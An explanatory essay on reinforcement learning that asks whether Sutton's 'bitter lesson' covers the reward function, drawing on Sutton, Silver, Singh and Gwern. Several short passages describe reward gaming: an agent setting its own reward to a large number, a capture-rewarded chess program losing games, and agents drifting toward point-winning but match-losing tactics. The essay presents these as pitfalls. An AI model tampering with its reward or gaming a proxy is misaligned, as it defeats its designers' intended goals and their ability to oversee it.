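# Reward as an external given in reinforcement learning, and whether the bitter lesson applies to it

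## Reward, value and the bitter lesson

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error. The agent receives a number, the reward, after each action and gradually changes its behaviour to increase its total reward over the long run. A rule called the reward function computes the reward from what happened, and in many applications people write that rule by hand. The agent learns how to earn more reward but does not choose the reward function.

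Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods running on ever more computation eventually beat methods that have human knowledge built in. A hand-written reward function looks at first like built-in human knowledge. Yet people commonly still supply it and let the machine learn the rest, in effect exempting reward from the lesson. Whether this exemption is justified depends partly on what reward is, and partly on what people mean when they say that a system "learned its reward", since they use the phrase for quite different things.

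### The loop and the return

Sutton and his co-author Andrew Barto set out the basic scheme in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2018), the third chapter of the field's standard textbook. One of their examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The agent is only the part of the robot's software that takes the high-level decisions. It observes the charge of the battery, which is either high or low. It then chooses an action: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or drive home to recharge. One time step later it receives a reward and a fresh observation, and the loop starts again. Each can earns +1, a flat battery that forces someone to come to the rescue costs 3, and everything else earns 0. (The textbook term for what the agent observes is the *state*, on the assumption that the observation holds everything from the past that matters for what comes next.)

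The designer chose the penalty of 3, and that choice affects whether the robot should search. Suppose that a search on a low battery brings in two cans on average if the battery lasts, and that the battery lasts four times in five. The expected reward for the next step is then 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.0, and searching looks worthwhile. If the designer had chosen a penalty of 10, the expected reward would be 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4, and the robot would do better to wait.

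That sum covers a single step, whereas the agent's target is the whole run of future rewards. Sutton and Barto call this total the return and usually define it as

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, the next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by 0.9, and the one after that by 0.81. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 later rewards count for more. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. For example, with γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. In a task with a natural end, such as a game, the designer can leave the discount out.

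### Reward is given, value is learned

An agent that wants a high return has to look past the next reward, and most reinforcement-learning methods do this by estimating values. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards. It depends on the agent's policy, π, which is its rule for choosing actions:

v_π(s) = E_π[ Gₜ | Sₜ = s ]

This is the average return over all the futures that could follow from state s if the agent keeps to policy π. The agent has to estimate these averages from experience, because they are not given to it. This estimate is the agent's value function.

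A small chain of states from the textbook shows the difference. The agent moves from the first state to the middle one, then to the last one, and a third move ends the episode. Each move earns a reward of 1. With γ at 0.9, we can find the true values by working backwards. The last state is worth 1, the middle state is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, and the first is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71. The agent doesn't know these values, so it starts by guessing 0 for every state. After each move, it replaces its guess for the state it left with the reward it got plus 0.9 times its guess for the state it entered.

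| State | Reward on leaving | Initial guess | After run 1 | After run 2 | After run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.71 |
| Middle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Last | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After three runs the guesses are exact. The rewards were the same on every run, however wrong the guesses were. But changing the rewards immediately changes the true values. If the designer gives no reward for the first two moves and 3 for the last, the undiscounted total is still 3, but the true values become 2.43, 2.7 and 3. The first state now has the lowest value instead of the highest, and the agent has to relearn its values.

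Value can also change while reward stays the same. In another of Sutton and Barto's examples, an agent moves around a five-by-five grid and gets a reward of −1 whenever it bumps into the edge. Leaving one special square always gives a reward of 10 and moves the agent to a square at the bottom edge. With γ at 0.9, the special square has a value of 8.8 for an agent that moves at random. This is less than the reward of 10 because the agent is likely to bump into the edge afterwards. For an agent with the best policy, the same square has a value of 24.4, because that agent walks straight back and gets the reward again.

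This distinction is the basis for Sutton and Barto's advice, in the same chapter, that designers should use reward to tell the agent what they want, not how to achieve it. A chess program should be rewarded for winning and not for capturing pieces, because a program rewarded for captures might learn to take pieces and lose the game. They recommend putting any useful hints into the agent's initial policy or initial value function, where later experience can correct them.

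### What "external" means

Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. This usually includes a robot's motors and sensors, and an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. Sutton and Barto also treat reward as external because it defines the task, even though they presume it is computed inside the body, in animals and machines alike. An agent that could change its reward at will could set it to a large number and would have nothing left to learn.

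An agent may know exactly how its reward is produced and still find the task hard, just as a person can know how a Rubik's cube turns without being able to solve it.

"External" means that the agent doesn't control the reward function, whoever or whatever made it. Natural selection made the one in an animal's brain, and it is external by the textbook's rule even though no person wrote it. If a computer search had produced the soda-can robot's reward function, that function would be just as external to the robot's learning agent as one that an engineer typed in. The convention rules out an agent that edits its own reward, but it doesn't require a human author.

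Where to draw the line between agent and environment is also partly a modeling choice. In *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, Murphy (2025) depicts an agent that computes its own rewards by comparing its internal state with an internal goal. The reward calculation is then inside the agent, but the question of where the goal came from remains.

Barto and several colleagues had already redrawn the textbook picture for a different reason. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to relate the theory to animal motivation, and they considered the usual diagram seriously misleading for that purpose. It has two boxes, agent and environment, with a "critic" in the environment that issues the rewards. A reader who equates the agent with a whole animal will conclude that reward reaches the animal from the outside world. Their version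 splits the environment in two:

```
               sensations                  states, reward signals
 EXTERNAL     ------------>   INTERNAL     ---------------------->   LEARNING
 ENVIRONMENT  <------------   ENVIRONMENT  <----------------------   AGENT
               actions        (critic)            decisions

                              |----------------- the animal -----------------|
```

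The external environment is the world in the everyday sense. It sends sensations to the internal environment, which consists of the bodily systems the learner does not control. The critic, which is part of the internal environment, turns these sensations and the body's condition into reward signals, so the same food can be much more rewarding to a hungry animal than to a full one. The learning agent is a small part of the animal. It receives states and reward signals and sends back decisions, which the muscles turn into actions. Singh and colleagues stress that this does not change the substance of the theory and only makes it less abstract and harder to misread.

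Their paper also distinguishes the critic in the diagram from the confusingly named "adaptive critic" in some systems, which is part of the agent and estimates values. They match the two critics to the older psychological terms "primary reward" and "secondary reward". Primary rewards, such as food for a hungry animal, work because evolution wired them in. Secondary rewards, which correspond to the value function, are things an animal has come to like because they have predicted primary ones.

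Curiosity was a test case for the distinction between primary and secondary rewards. An influential theory by the psychologist Clark Hull implied that animals explore because exploring has led to food or safety before, which would make it a secondary reward. But children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned any such connection. Secondary rewards also lose their effect when primary rewards stop following them, while the chance to explore remains rewarding. Singh and colleagues therefore class curiosity as a primary reward, which the animal does not learn during its life.

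### The reward hypothesis

This scheme rests on the reward hypothesis. In Sutton's wording, it holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximizing "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", the reward. "Scalar" means that the reward is one number at a time, so a designer who cares about both speed and safety has to decide how much safety a given gain in speed is worth. "Expected" means that the agent should do well on average over chance events, and "cumulative" means that the total matters more than any single reward.

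Accounts of the reward hypothesis's origin differ slightly. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) attributes it to Sutton and cites a 2004 text of his. *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Taha's report on a public discussion with Sutton in Toronto, gives the same date. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) credits it jointly to Sutton and the computer scientist Michael Littman, and the textbook's historical notes credit Littman with suggesting it. The hypothesis is still a normal part of the curriculum. Abel and Herrmann presented it in the familiar wording in *Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 lecture at the University of Edinburgh. It also has critics within the field, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts it as one of the three dogmas.

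Bowling and colleagues, who worked out the conditions under which the hypothesis holds, noticed that the word "received" has two readings. On the first, the agent can compute the reward from its own observations, so the goal is in a sense its own. On the second, an outside observer supplies the reward, and the goal belongs to that observer. They point out that practice often follows the second reading, with a designer who wants something and a separate agent that has to pursue it. On both readings, the hypothesis is about whether a reward function exists that captures a given goal. How to find that function is a separate question, so one could accept the hypothesis in full and still think that people are bad at writing rewards.

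### The argument of "The Bitter Lesson"

Sutton's short essay argues from history. It begins with the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. He thinks most researchers plan as though their computing power will stay constant. If it did, adding human expertise would be one of the few ways to improve a system. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it do better.

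He supports this with four cases. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Most computer-chess researchers had been working on methods that used human understanding of the game. They took the result badly, objecting that brute force was not a general strategy and was not how people play. In Go, about twenty years later, researchers had put enormous effort into using human knowledge to avoid search, and that effort proved irrelevant or worse once others applied search effectively at scale. Learning a value function through self-play also mattered in Go.

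In the 1970s, the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech-recognition competition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, a statistical method that needed much more computation, and they won. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on huge collections of data, later relied even less on human knowledge and even more on computation. In computer vision, researchers first had programs look for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed image features. Modern networks have dropped all of these and keep only convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image, and a few assumptions about which changes to an image make no difference.

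Sutton finds four steps in this history:

1. Researchers try to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even holds it back.
4. The breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that scales up computation through search and learning.

Sutton therefore advises researchers to focus on search and learning, the two methods that seem to scale without limit. He says they should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, symmetries or other agents, because the complexity of these things is endless. They should build in "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity". He wants systems that can discover things as people do, and argues that building in people's discoveries makes it harder to see how discovery works.

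This evidence is suggestive but fairly loose. Sutton picked the four fields himself and names no case that went the other way. He also concedes that human knowledge and computation need not conflict in principle. He thinks they compete in practice because time spent on one is taken from the other, and because researchers become attached to their approach. His vision example contains an exception, since convolution is a structure that people built in and that survived. The lesson is best read as a strong tendency with a plausible cause. It concerns knowledge about how to see, hear or play, and the essay does not mention reward.

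### Three things people call "learning the reward"

The passage on Go mentions a learned value function, which is different from a learned reward. People who speak of a "learned reward" probably most often mean a learned value function, and terms such as "adaptive critic" and "secondary reward" make the two easy to confuse. For the soda-can robot, learning a value function means discovering that a low battery tends to lead to poor returns and acting accordingly. Whatever the robot learns about batteries, the reward is still +1 for a can and −3 for a rescue. In Go, self-play likewise improved the program's predictions of who would win without changing the rules for winning. The success of learned value functions is therefore no evidence for or against learned rewards.

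Fitting a reward model is different because the machine learns the rule that computes the reward, and it learns that rule from somebody's judgements. Suppose the office wants a robot that collects cans and also keeps out of people's way, but nobody manages to write a formula for the second requirement. The designers could show staff pairs of recordings, ask which robot behaved better, and train a neural network to give the preferred recording the higher score. The network's score then replaces the hand-written reward. Bowling and colleagues mention other material a reward model can learn from, such as demonstrations of the desired behaviour. Murphy's chapter on language models has separate entries for reward models that learn from human feedback and those that learn from another AI system's feedback.

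In the remaining procedure, an outer search, nobody judges single pieces of behaviour. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, took evolution as their model for it, and the 2010 paper with the redrawn diagram gives a formal version. One starts with a learning agent, a set of candidate reward functions, a range of environments, and a fitness function F that scores an agent's whole life. The search picks a candidate r, lets the agent learn from r in environments drawn from the range, and records the history h of everything that happened. It scores that history with F, and after trying many candidates it keeps the one with the best average:

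r* = the r that maximizes E[ F(h) ]

For the robot, F might be the number of cans in the bin after a month. The candidate rewards might set the rescue penalty at 1, 3 or 10, and some might add a small bonus for entering a room the robot has not visited lately. A candidate with the bonus could score highest even though F does not count room visits, because robots that learn from it find more cans. Evolution offers a parallel. An animal cannot observe how many descendants it will leave, so that number is useless to it as a reward signal. But it can taste sugar, and a liking for sweet things generally helped its ancestors reproduce.

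The internal reward, which the agent learns from, can thus differ from the designer's objective, which is the score the agent's builders use to judge it. In the robot's case that objective is F. Reward models and outer search are both relevant to the exemption because they change the number the agent learns to increase, whereas learning a value function does not. People still provide the judgements for a reward model, or choose the AI system that provides them, and they choose F and the set of candidates for an outer search.

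## What advocates of the bitter lesson have said about reward

Some statements of the bitter lesson do not mention reward, so we cannot tell from them whether reward is meant to be exempt. Others describe reward as something the agent receives from outside while it learns everything else. Some proposals have a machine learn part of the reward, and a few extend the lesson to all of it. Most of the record comes from Sutton and his former student David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo.

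### What the essay leaves open

Sutton's essay never mentions reward, so we can only guess from his general advice how he would have classed a hand-written one, and that advice can be read either way. He wants agents that can discover things, "not which contain what we have discovered", and a designer who has worked out that the soda-can robot should get a penalty of 3 for a flat battery has discovered something and built it in. But the things Sutton tells researchers not to build in, such as ideas about space and objects, all describe the outside world, while the penalty expresses what the designer wants.

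His evidence doesn't settle the matter either, because nobody disputed the goal in any of his four cases. In chess, the researchers who relied on human understanding and those who relied on search both wanted to win games. In speech recognition, both camps wanted to identify the spoken words correctly. Nobody compared a program with a hand-written goal to one whose goal was found by search, so these cases cannot show which would have done better.

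Sutton restated the lesson in 2026 in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Khurram Javed, his former student and business partner, added that one can test whether a method depends on people by asking if it would carry on while the engineers were on vacation. He thinks synthetic training data fail this test, because a person has to decide which data are good. A hand-written reward would seem to fail too, because a person has to decide which behaviour is good. But Javed was talking about data and simulators, and he takes the goal for granted in his own example, where somebody wants a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat, and the drone learns how to do it from its own experience.

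### Reward as an input

The exemption is easier to see where Sutton describes a whole agent. In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) laid out a research programme for the following five to ten years and invoked the bitter lesson by name. They play down human input such as human-labelled training sets. Their basic agent has four parts, all of which it may learn: perception, which summarizes past experience; policies, which choose actions; value functions; and a model that predicts what an action will lead to.

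The first step of their plan applies this even to the step size, the setting that determines how much a learning system changes in response to an error. An expert usually picks the step size by hand, and Sutton and colleagues want an algorithm to replace "all of that user expertise".

Advocates of the bitter lesson treat reward as a signal from the environment that "defines the ultimate goal of the agent", and they count it as part of the agent's experience, together with observations and actions. This follows the textbook's convention, but it leaves a large gap in a programme meant to do without human input, because an engineer who is not supposed to label examples for the agent may still write the rule that scores everything it does.

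A year earlier, *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, had given a reason not to worry about this gap. It proposed that intelligence and the abilities that go with it can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. The reward hypothesis concerns whether rewards can express every goal, whereas this claim concerns the abilities an agent would develop while pursuing any one goal. For example, a squirrel that only wants to be less hungry still has to recognize good nuts, crack them, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the location.

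The most extreme example in "Reward is Enough" is an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To do this well, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, or start a company. Silver and colleagues conclude that the emergence of intelligence may be "quite robust to the nature of the reward signal". They suggest that people often want to manipulate the reward because they believe only a carefully constructed one could produce general intelligence.

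Their best evidence is AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo. Earlier Go researchers had split the game into openings, shapes, tactics and endgames, with a separate objective for each. AlphaZero's reward was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From that reward alone, it learned all of these skills and how to combine them, and the same method worked for chess. This shows that a simple reward can be enough in a game. Their extension of the claim to the whole natural world is a conjecture, and they offer no guarantee about how quickly such an agent would learn.

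Even if the conjecture is right, the choice of reward is unimportant only to someone who wants intelligence and does not mind what it is used for. A highly intelligent pebble collector would be no use to a person who wanted a clean kitchen. The kitchen robot in "Reward Is Enough" maximizes a measure of cleanliness, which, according to a footnote, a human could provide by occasionally inspecting the kitchen. That person's judgments strongly affect what the robot does, though they may have little effect on how capable it becomes.

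In another footnote, the paper allows for an internal reward that differs from the design goal, as long as somebody or something chose it to serve that goal, and cites the 2010 paper on outer search that Singh co-wrote. It also gives evolution a similar role, suggesting that selection for fitness may explain the brain an infant is born with and that learning from an intrinsic reward may explain how it becomes an adult brain. The paper therefore acknowledges that a search could produce the reward an agent learns from, but does not make this part of its argument.

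Sutton gave a shorter explanation later that year in a conversation with Stephen Hanson, transcribed in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). Hanson thought the paper should have explained how agents build models of the world. Sutton replied that the paper was about the problem, not the methods for solving it: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." If reward is part of the problem, the bitter lesson need not apply to it, because that lesson is about solutions. McGill University's course slides on the paper, *Reward is Enough*, suggest "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a better title, which also includes the goal among the things needed.

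### "The reward function is arbitrary"

Sutton gave his most direct public answer in September 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him, in *Richard Sutton*, what the reward function would be for a general agent that never stops learning. Sutton said that it is "arbitrary". In chess the reward would be for winning, for a squirrel it might have to do with nuts, and for animals in general it is for avoiding pain and acquiring pleasure. He added that there should also be a component for the agent's increasing understanding of its environment, which he called a sort of intrinsic motivation.

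These two remarks do not fit together perfectly, because if the reward function is arbitrary, there is nothing it should contain. Sutton probably meant that the theory works with any reward function but that a good general agent would also benefit from curiosity. A reward for curiosity, though, is somebody's idea about what helps an agent learn. In the evolutionary account by Singh and his co-authors, natural selection put curiosity into the animal's reward. Sutton did not say who or what would put it into a machine's reward, or how anyone would measure an increase in understanding.

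Patel also asked about goals whose reward comes very late, such as founding a company and selling it ten years later. People seem to give themselves smaller rewards along the way. Sutton explained this with the value function. Progress raises the founder's estimate of eventual success, and that rise reinforces whatever step led to it. In this account, the agent learns the estimates that encourage it along the way, but the reward after ten years stays the same.

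Sutton argued that an agent needs some goal before any action can count as right or wrong. He faults language models for lacking one, and when he described the scalable method, learning from experience without instruction, he began with "First of all, you have a goal." None of this depends on believing that people know what to reward. When Patel suggested giving AI systems robust and prosocial values, Sutton asked whether there are any universal values that everyone can agree on.

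Later in the interview Patel asked whether the bitter lesson would still hold once there were millions of artificial researchers who could handcraft solutions. "The bitter lesson, who cares about that?" Sutton replied. He called it an empirical observation about a particular period of 70 years, which need not apply to the next 70. If the lesson only describes that period, Sutton can consistently leave reward out of it, because those 70 years contain no contest over reward. But in the same interview he also applied the lesson to the future, predicting that systems learning from experience would overtake language models and that this would be another instance of it. Since he uses the lesson to forecast what will happen to one kind of human input, it is reasonable to ask whether it also applies to reward, which is another kind.

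### Agents that set their own subproblems

Sutton's current design for an agent is OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the abstract of a talk by Sutton, describes an agent whose components all learn continually. The agent is also supposed to keep creating its own abstractions. MIT CSAIL's announcement of a later lecture lists five steps for doing this: the agent creates a new feature, poses the subproblem of achieving that feature, learns to solve the subproblem, learns a model of what the solution leads to, and plans with the model.

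For the soda-can robot, the feature might be "close to the charger". The robot, rather than an engineer, would make getting there a subproblem, and it would practise until it had a reliable routine. It would then learn that the routine typically leads to a full battery, some lost time and perhaps a can spotted on the way. After that it could plan with "go to the charger" as a single step, without planning each turn of its wheels.

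An OaK agent does invent goals, in the form of subproblems. In his lecture at MIT in May 2026, Sutton compared this to a baby moving from one toy to the next and trying to make a sound happen again. But *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), an article in the student newspaper The Tech, describes the subproblems as serving the pursuit of reward, which the agent does not invent. The Decoder lists the reward hypothesis as one of OaK's three core principles, along with generality and learning from experience.

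Sutton presented OaK at MIT as a design that respects the bitter lesson. He wants the agent's mind to be general and to contain "nothing specific to the world". A reward for soda cans is specific to a world with soda cans, so his description is accurate only because the reward function counts as part of the environment. What the lesson covers therefore depends on where the textbook draws the boundary between agent and environment.

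Sutton said in the lecture, "An intelligent agent has to be able to tell herself that it's doing well." He was probably talking about the value function rather than reward, since he had described the value function to Hanson in 2021 as the agent's intuitive sense of how well it is doing. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he similarly argued in June 2026 that generative AI imitates well but cannot evaluate its own outputs, and so cannot make real discoveries. An agent that evaluates its own work still needs a standard, and in OaK the reward provides that standard.

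OaK is still mostly a plan. Sutton acknowledged at MIT that he had no large-scale examples, chiefly because networks that keep learning still tend to forget old skills or lose the ability to learn new ones. He and Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to work on the idea. Nichols (2026) reported the launch that July in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*.

### A learned reward with human feedback above it

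Sutton's one detailed proposal for learning a reward is in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 book chapter he wrote with Silver. They predict that agents will soon learn mainly from what happens when they act, and much less from text and ratings that people produce. Silver and Sutton argue that this requires a different kind of reward.

Silver and Sutton begin with what they call human prejudgement, as when an expert rates a health agent's advice before anyone has followed it. An agent that learns from such ratings cannot discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate, so the expert's understanding limits its performance. This is very close to the argument of the bitter lesson, applied to human judgement in the reward. They want "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. For example, a cook's opinion of a cake recipe is a prejudgement, whereas a report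 from someone who has eaten the cake is grounded. People can therefore still supply the reward if they are reacting to what happened.

Silver and Sutton think there will be no shortage of such signals. Sorted by kind, the ones they list are:

- **money:** cost, profit, sales, income, stocks and economic indicators
- **the body:** hunger, pleasure or pain, and health metrics
- **performance:** exam results, accuracy, error rates, success, productivity, efficiency and yields
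- **the physical world:** distance, speed, power, energy consumption and climate metrics
- **attention:** visits and likes

A grounded signal isn't limited by what experts know, but people may not want more of what it measures. An agent that maximized likes, for example, would be responding to real events and could still be a nuisance. Silver and Sutton recognize this problem. They repeat the 2021 idea that pursuing a single signal well enough might produce broad intelligence, but they concede that this does not seem to meet the needs of an assistant that users can steer.

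They sketch one solution and say that others may exist. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs the reward as a single number. The network selects or combines signals to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness" it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and for "help me learn Spanish" it might use exam results. The user also occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network.

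Suppose the fitness reward starts at one point per thousand steps and one point per hour of sleep. The agent can nudge its user towards a hard routine of 14,000 steps and 5 hours of sleep a day, or a gentler one of 9,000 steps and 8 hours.

| | Hard routine | Gentle routine |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at 1 point per hour of sleep | 14 + 5 = 19 | 9 + 8 = 17 |
| Reward at 3 points per hour of sleep | 14 + 15 = 29 | 9 + 24 = 33 |

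At first the agent favours the hard routine. When the user complains of exhaustion, the network raises the weight on sleep to three points an hour, without the user having to write a formula, and the gentle routine then earns more reward.

Silver and Sutton call this a bi-level optimization, which means one optimization inside another. They describe it in words. In symbols, with φ (phi) for the adjustable settings of the reward network, it could look like this:

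lower level: π_φ = the policy with the highest expected return under the reward r_φ

upper level: φ* = the φ that maximizes E[ user feedback when the agent follows π_φ ]

The upper level has the same form as the outer search that Singh and his co-authors described, with user feedback in place of the fitness function F. The main difference is that their search tries many reward functions on many agents, whereas Silver and Sutton imagine fine-tuning one agent's reward while it works. They hope a small amount of human feedback would support a large amount of learning from the environment.

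In a footnote to the proposal, Silver and Sutton say that one may also regard the grounded human feedback as a single reward function that forms the agent's overall objective. The network's output is then an intrinsic reward, which the agent constructs to do better on that objective. This matters a good deal for the exemption, because the machine learns its reward only if "reward" means the number that trains the policy from moment to moment. If it means the overall objective, the reward comes from outside, as in the textbook.

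The proposal is also meant to improve safety. Silver and Sutton discuss the thought experiment in which a machine turns the whole Earth into paperclips. They suggest that signs of human concern could change the reward function well before that point, but say perfect alignment is not guaranteed. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes has objected to the two-level scheme. Silver and Sutton sketch the scheme in a few paragraphs, with no experiment to support it, so the sketch is evidence of their views but not of whether the scheme would work.

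"Welcome to the Era of Experience" also tries to explain why reinforcement learning had not moved from simulators to everyday life. It contrasts "closed problems with singular, precisely defined rewards" with open-ended problems whose many rewards seem ill-defined. That comes close to admitting that someone has to find the reward and that finding it can be hard. Yet elsewhere the chapter quotes with approval what the Chinese company DeepSeek said about training a language model: "we simply provide it with the right incentives".

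Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, two of its investors, describe the company's aim as a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, with no pre-training. This description doesn't specify where the superlearner's reward would come from.

### Discovered learning rules and generated environments

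Silver and Singh also worked on *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), in which a machine searched for the learning rule itself. The researchers trained a population of agents in many environments. A separate network took in each agent's experience and produced targets for the agent's policy and predictions. An outer process adjusted this network so that the agents it guided collected more reward. The resulting rule beat all existing ones on a standard set of Atari games and also did well on tests that were not part of the search.

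This is a striking success for the bitter lesson, because researchers had refined such rules by hand for decades. The experiment uses reward both as an input to the learning rule and as the measure for evaluating the rule in the outer process. In the Atari games, the reward for both purposes comes from the game's own score. The machine replaced the researchers' method for increasing the score but did not change the score itself.

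Jeff Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019) starts from a trend much like the one Sutton described, in which hand-designed solutions in machine learning eventually give way to learned ones. Clune proposes an "AI-generating algorithm" that would produce general AI by itself. It would learn the architecture of its networks, learn the learning algorithms, and generate the environments in which agents train. Clune doesn't list reward separately, but an environment in reinforcement learning normally comes with one, so an algorithm that generates environments also needs a source of rewards.

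In OMNI-EPIC, a 2024 system by Maxence Faldor, Clune and others, a language model writes the code for new tasks, including their reward functions. For example, a task might reward the agent for getting through an obstacle course quickly without touching red objects. The system looks for tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the agent and that a language model judges interesting. Engineers no longer write each reward, but they chose these two criteria, and the language model's judgments of what is interesting are based largely on human writing. Mathewson has explicitly called for applying the bitter lesson to reward.

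### How consistent the record is

The statements can be sorted by how they treat the reward that the agent learns from.

| Statement | Source of the reward | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Sutton, 2019 essay | Not mentioned | Silent |
| Clune, 2019, and OMNI-EPIC, 2024 | Generated with the environment, explicitly so in 2024 | Extends the lesson to it |
| Silver and colleagues, 2021 | The environment; almost any reward may do | Exempts it |
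| Sutton and colleagues, 2022 | The environment | Exempts it |
| Silver and Sutton, 2025 | A network that user feedback adjusts | Partly learns it |
| Sutton's interview with Patel, 2025 | "Arbitrary", with curiosity added | Exempts it |
| Oh and colleagues, 2025 | The environment | Exempts it |
| Sutton on OaK, 2025–26 | Outside the agent, which invents subproblems | Exempts it |

Sutton usually exempts reward from the bitter lesson, but neither he nor anyone else argues for the exemption in these passages. Instead, they define reward as part of the environment, the agent's experience or the problem, and apply the lesson to whatever remains. The 2019 essay contains no such definition, so it would be wrong to cite it as a defence of hand-written rewards or an attack on them.

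The 2025 chapter departs from this practice, apparently because it deals with a different question. *Reward is enough* is about how an agent becomes intelligent, and a reward for collecting pebbles may serve that purpose as well as any other. In the chapter, Silver and Sutton also want an assistant that does what its user asks, and they do not trust a fixed reward to produce one. The two positions are compatible, because even if almost any reward might produce intelligence, a person may not be able to write down the right one for a particular job. But they give the exemption a narrower basis than Sutton's general remarks suggest.

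## The view that reward states the problem and so need not be learned

Sutton suggested to Hanson that reward belongs to the problem and not to the solution. If so, nobody should expect a learner to find it, just as nobody expects a student to set the exam. That would justify exempting reward from the bitter lesson, but the view needs an argument, because calling reward "the problem" doesn't show that people are good at stating it. Some of the available arguments support only the need for a standard outside the learner, while others would support a reward function written by an engineer.

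### Every learned reward needs a further score

A machine that learns a reward needs a score to tell better rewards from worse ones. If it learns that score too, it needs another score to do so. The chain has to end with a score that the machine did not learn.

Suppose a company rents can-collecting robots to ten offices and uses three levels of learning. At the bottom, each robot learns its behaviour from an internal reward r. In the middle, an outer search chooses r by a fitness function F. At the top, another search chooses F by a score G, the number of offices that renew their contracts. There are two candidates for r. "Cans only" gives +1 per can, and "cans and courtesy" also takes off 2 whenever the robot gets in someone's way. Robots trained on them might do as follows in a month:

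| Internal reward r | Cans | Complaints | F = cans | F = cans − 10 × complaints | G: renewals out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cans only | 900 | 40 | 900 | 500 | 3 |
| Cans and courtesy | 700 | 5 | 700 | 650 | 8 |

If F simply counts cans, the middle search picks "cans only". If F also subtracts complaints, it picks "cans and courtesy". The top search tries both versions of F and finds that subtracting complaints leads to eight renewals instead of three. It therefore keeps that version, and "cans and courtesy" with it. In symbols:

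r*(F) = the r that maximizes E[ F ] for robots trained on r

F* = the F that maximizes E[ G ] for robots trained on r*(F)

Nobody searched for G. The company could add a fourth level that chooses between renewals and some other measure by their effect on profit, but then nobody would have searched for profit. With n levels, the machine can learn at most n − 1 of the scores.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is about G, the top score, whereas the exemption is about r, the agent's own reward. In this example, people supplied G, and the machine found both F and r. The argument seems to exempt hand-written rewards only because most systems have a single level, where G and r are the same number.

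In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern describes many natural and social systems as nested in this way. A slow "outer loss" measures what finally matters, and a fast "inner loss" guides most of the learning but may guide it in the wrong direction. (A loss is a score a system tries to minimize, or a reward with the sign reversed.) For a company, the outer loss is bankruptcy. Gwern imagines a business owner with no other feedback, who makes millions or billions of decisions and then learns only whether the company survived. That result is hard to fake, but it barely helps anyone work out which decisions were good. Companies therefore judge their staff by internal measures, such as the number of daily users, and bankruptcy eventually removes companies whose measures were badly wrong.

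Gwern's example from machine learning is a team of agents that Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind trained to play Capture the Flag in a video game. Each agent learned from moment to moment from internal rewards for events such as capturing a flag, rather than from winning, which was the score that the researchers supplied. A slower process compared 30 agents by the matches they won and replaced the weak ones with altered copies of the strong ones and their internal rewards.

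Gwern also expects that without the outer loss, the Capture the Flag agents would drift into playing for themselves or into tactics that win points but lose matches. The essay's wider parallels with markets and evolution do not test its argument, but they illustrate a tension in the regress argument. A score trustworthy enough to serve as the top-level objective is often too slow and coarse to learn from directly, which is a reason to let a search find the reward that the agent uses.

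Pain is fixed for the person who feels it, but evolution found it by a search over many generations. Gwern treats it as an outer loss for a person's plans, because people can't dismiss it when it is inconvenient. For patients who couldn't feel pain, researchers once made gloves and socks that warned of heat and pressure, but the patients ignored the warnings. When the researchers added electric shocks, some patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again. Their behavior supports the textbook's rule that a learner must not control its own reward.

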